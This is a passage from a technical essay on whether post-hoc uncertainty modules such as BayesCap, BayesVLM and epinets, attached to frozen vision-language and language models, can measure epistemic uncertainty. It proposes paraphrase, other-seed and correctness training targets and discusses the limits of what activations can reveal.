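$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(g,h)] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_{g,i}^2+\sigma_{g,i}^2)}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_{h,i}^2+\sigma_{h,i}^2)}}$$

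For example, suppose both means have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. If the image's variances add up to 0.25 and the caption has none, the expected similarity falls to $0.8/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.72$. A similar formula gives the variance of the similarity, and the method uses both numbers to calculate class probabilities, so an uncertain image gets less extreme probabilities.

Across seven image-classification tests, the average ECE was 6.2% for an open version of CLIP, 3.8% with temperature scaling and 2.3% with BayesVLM. Accuracy hardly changed.

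Two details make it doubtful that the variances measure support from the training data. Baumann and colleagues chose how heavily to weight the data by what gave the best predictions on ImageNet, so the width of the posterior does not come from the number of training pairs. They also repeated the calculation with captions from a different public dataset, and the average ECE was again 2.3%. This makes the method easier to use on models whose training data is secret. But if the method is equally well calibrated without the model's own training data, its calibration doesn't show that the variances reflect what the model learned from.

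### The missing target

To attach BayesCap to an open language model, a researcher could record the hidden state $h$ at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and train a small network to output a copy $\tilde h$ and a variance. But BayesCap's loss also requires the true value $y$. For a blurry photograph, $y$ is the sharp original, but nobody knows which vector the language model should have computed.

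The obvious choice is to use $h$ itself as the target. With an ordinary Gaussian, the likelihood part of the loss for one coordinate is then

$$\frac{(\tilde h - h)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\sigma^2 = (\tilde h - h)^2$, so the predicted variance is the module's squared copying error. If a larger module halves the copying error, the predicted standard deviation also halves, although the language model hasn't changed. A module that copied perfectly would give zero uncertainty for every association, whether true or false.

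ProbVLM's experiments support this. One part of its loss uses the embedding as its own target, and the other uses the matching image or caption. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the adapter needed the second part to produce meaningful uncertainties. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) provides related evidence from language models. It trained an autoencoder on the embeddings of event descriptions to recover the events' probabilities. The recovered probabilities were less accurate and less consistent when the autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct the embeddings than when training also imposed rules of probability.

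### Three substitute targets

The designs below are proposals. A researcher would collect several thousand facts and split them by subject into training and test sets, so that the module can't score well by remembering subjects. The module would be a small network that reads the hidden state at the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the language model's layers. One of the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias would suit the paraphrase and seed targets, because nine other runs of the same model are public. The correctness target needs a model that answers more questions correctly, such as Mistral-7B.

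| Target | Training data | Loss | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact in a paraphrase | 20 phrasings of each fact, paired at random | Gaussian likelihood of one phrasing's state, given the other's | Compare predicted and measured variance on new facts and phrasings |
| The aligned state from another seed | The same prompts in five other runs | Gaussian likelihood of the other runs' states | Check coverage on new facts in the four remaining runs |
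| A correctness label | Questions marked by whether the model answered correctly | Cross-entropy | Measure AUROC and calibration on a different question set |

**Paraphrases.** The module reads the state $h_i$ from one phrasing and outputs a mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ for the state $h_j$ from another. For each coordinate, the loss is

$$\frac{(h_j - m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log s^2$$

BayesCap's copying term would make the module overestimate the variance here. If the states for a fact vary around their average with variance $v$, the states for two randomly chosen phrasings have an average squared difference of $2v$. A module forced to copy $h_i$ would therefore learn about twice the right variance. Without the copying term, it can learn to output the fact's average state and a variance close to $v$.

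The result measures how much the representation depends on wording. Representations of rare facts may well depend on it more, since these facts appear in fewer phrasings in the training data, but a myth that appears in thousands of phrasings could have a very small variance. The module mainly saves time, because a researcher can also measure the variance directly by running the 20 phrasings.

**Another seed.** Two runs may represent the same fact in unrelated directions, so the researcher first has to align them. She could run both on the same ordinary text and find the rotation $R$ that minimises

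$$\sum_t \lVert h_t - R\,h'_t \rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ and $h'_t$ are the two runs' states at token $t$. The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_t h_t h_t'^\top$. The module then learns to predict $R\,h'$ from $h$, with the same loss as for paraphrases.

Imperfect alignment between runs adds error to every fact. Suppose this error contributes a variance of 4, and real differences between runs add 1 for a rare fact. The module would learn a variance of 4 for a fact that both runs learned equally well and 5 for the rare fact, so the rare fact would look only slightly less certain. A more flexible alignment would reduce the error but could also remove real differences.

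A better target would be the association strength $a(\theta')$ in the other runs, which is one number per run and needs no alignment. The loss keeps the same form, and the module outputs a mean and variance for $a(\theta')$. This variance comes closest to posterior spread, although all the runs are trained on the same corpus and would repeat any mistake in it.

The researcher could measure the spread across the ten PolyPythias directly, so the module would be most useful for a model that has no other runs, such as GPT-J. But a module trained on the PolyPythias can't take GPT-J's hidden states as input, because they have 4,096 coordinates and the PolyPythias' have 1,024. She would need inputs that have the same meaning in both models, such as the shape of the path that Eusebi and colleagues traced through the layers. The module should also predict the spread better than a simple regression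 on the probability of the answer. Otherwise, the hidden states add nothing.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) is a precedent for taking targets from another network. It trained probes on a small model's activations to predict labels produced with the help of a larger model, so that the probes could later work without the larger one. The larger model helps identify what a better model would know, whereas repeated training runs show how much the learning of a fact depends on chance.

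**Correctness.** Upadhyay and colleagues left discrete predictions to future work, but a yes-or-no target only requires a different likelihood. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the module outputs a probability $p$, the loss is

$$-c\log p - (1-c)\log(1-p)$$

*Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) used suitable models and questions, extracting hidden states from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B and taking factual questions from MMLU and TriviaQA. A researcher could train the module on one dataset and test it on the other. The module would measure confidence in the answer. It would be a correctness probe, like the sparse regression that Dakhmouche and colleagues trained to predict whether an answer is right, so it should give a well-supported myth a low score.

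### Attempts on language models

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published BayesCap-style module that outputs a distribution over the hidden states of a frozen text-generating model. The nearest example, *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026), uses BERT, which encodes text but does not generate it. An added module predicts an average direction for a text's embedding and a concentration around that direction. A low concentration indicates ambiguous or noisy text, so it again reflects mainly aleatoric uncertainty.

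Modules for text-generating models produce scores instead. *SpanUQ* (2026) reads hidden states from three layers of a frozen model, marks meaningful stretches of the answer, and gives each one an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. Its training targets are based on how much the model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly, so they reflect output-level confidence, as do the targets for semantic entropy probes.

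*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) treats the hidden states from several upper layers as samples and measures their variation. It explicitly does not assume they are exact samples from the weight posterior. The hidden states all come from one set of weights, so their variation can't show what another training run would have learned. *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) instead builds random variables into the model's own hidden units.

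An epinet is an added module that is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. It reads the frozen network's features $r$ together with a random vector $z$, and adds a correction to the output:

$$e(r, z) = e^P(r, z) + e^L(r, z)$$

The network $e^P$ has fixed random weights, so its output varies with $z$. Training $e^L$ to predict well for every $z$ makes it cancel that variation wherever there are training examples. Elsewhere, the predictions still vary with $z$, which indicates a lack of data.

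*Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) proposed adding an epinet to Llama-2. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) attached one to BERT's final hidden layer to help choose which examples to label. In that design, the spread in predictions depends on the labelled sentiment examples, not on BERT's pretraining text.

A researcher could instead train an epinet on the Pile, on top of a frozen Pythia model. The spread would then depend on the text Pythia was trained on, but it would measure how well the Pile determines a correction to Pythia's features, which would stay fixed, as they do in BayesVLM.

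### What activations leave out

A module's output depends only on the activations it reads, and these depend only on the weights and the prompt. If two training sets led to the same weights, any such module would produce the same output for both, even if one set contained a thousand independent accounts of a fact and the other a single page. Similarly, nobody can calculate an opinion poll's margin of error from the published 52% alone, because it also depends on how many people the pollster asked.

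Different training sets rarely produce identical weights, so strong evidence may leave a recognisable trace in them. The regression by Merullo and colleagues recovered some information about how often words occur in the training text. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) argues that a frozen network's predictions can reveal structure that indicates epistemic uncertainty, and uses that structure to detect unfamiliar inputs.

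BayesCap can also detect unfamiliar inputs. Upadhyay and colleagues attached it to a network that estimates distances in photographs of German roads. BayesCap's average uncertainty separated these photographs from those of Indian roads and unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a score based on the frozen network's features. But a language model's association can be weakly supported even when the input is familiar, for example if its training data mentions a tower often but gives the tower's location only once.

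A module that learns such a regularity also depends on new models being trained in a similar way. Suppose it learned from models trained on each page once, where a strong trace meant that many independent pages supported the fact. A model trained on one page a hundred times might have the same trace, and the module would then rate a badly supported fact as well supported.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses the law of total variance to split the variance of the hidden state into two parts. The epistemic part is the variance between networks with different weights, which is zero for a single fixed set of weights. According to the paper, the split therefore relies on ensembles, dropout or another Bayesian treatment of the weights. A module can learn to predict the epistemic part only if its training targets come from networks with different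 weights. Of the three substitutes, only the target from other seeds meets this condition.
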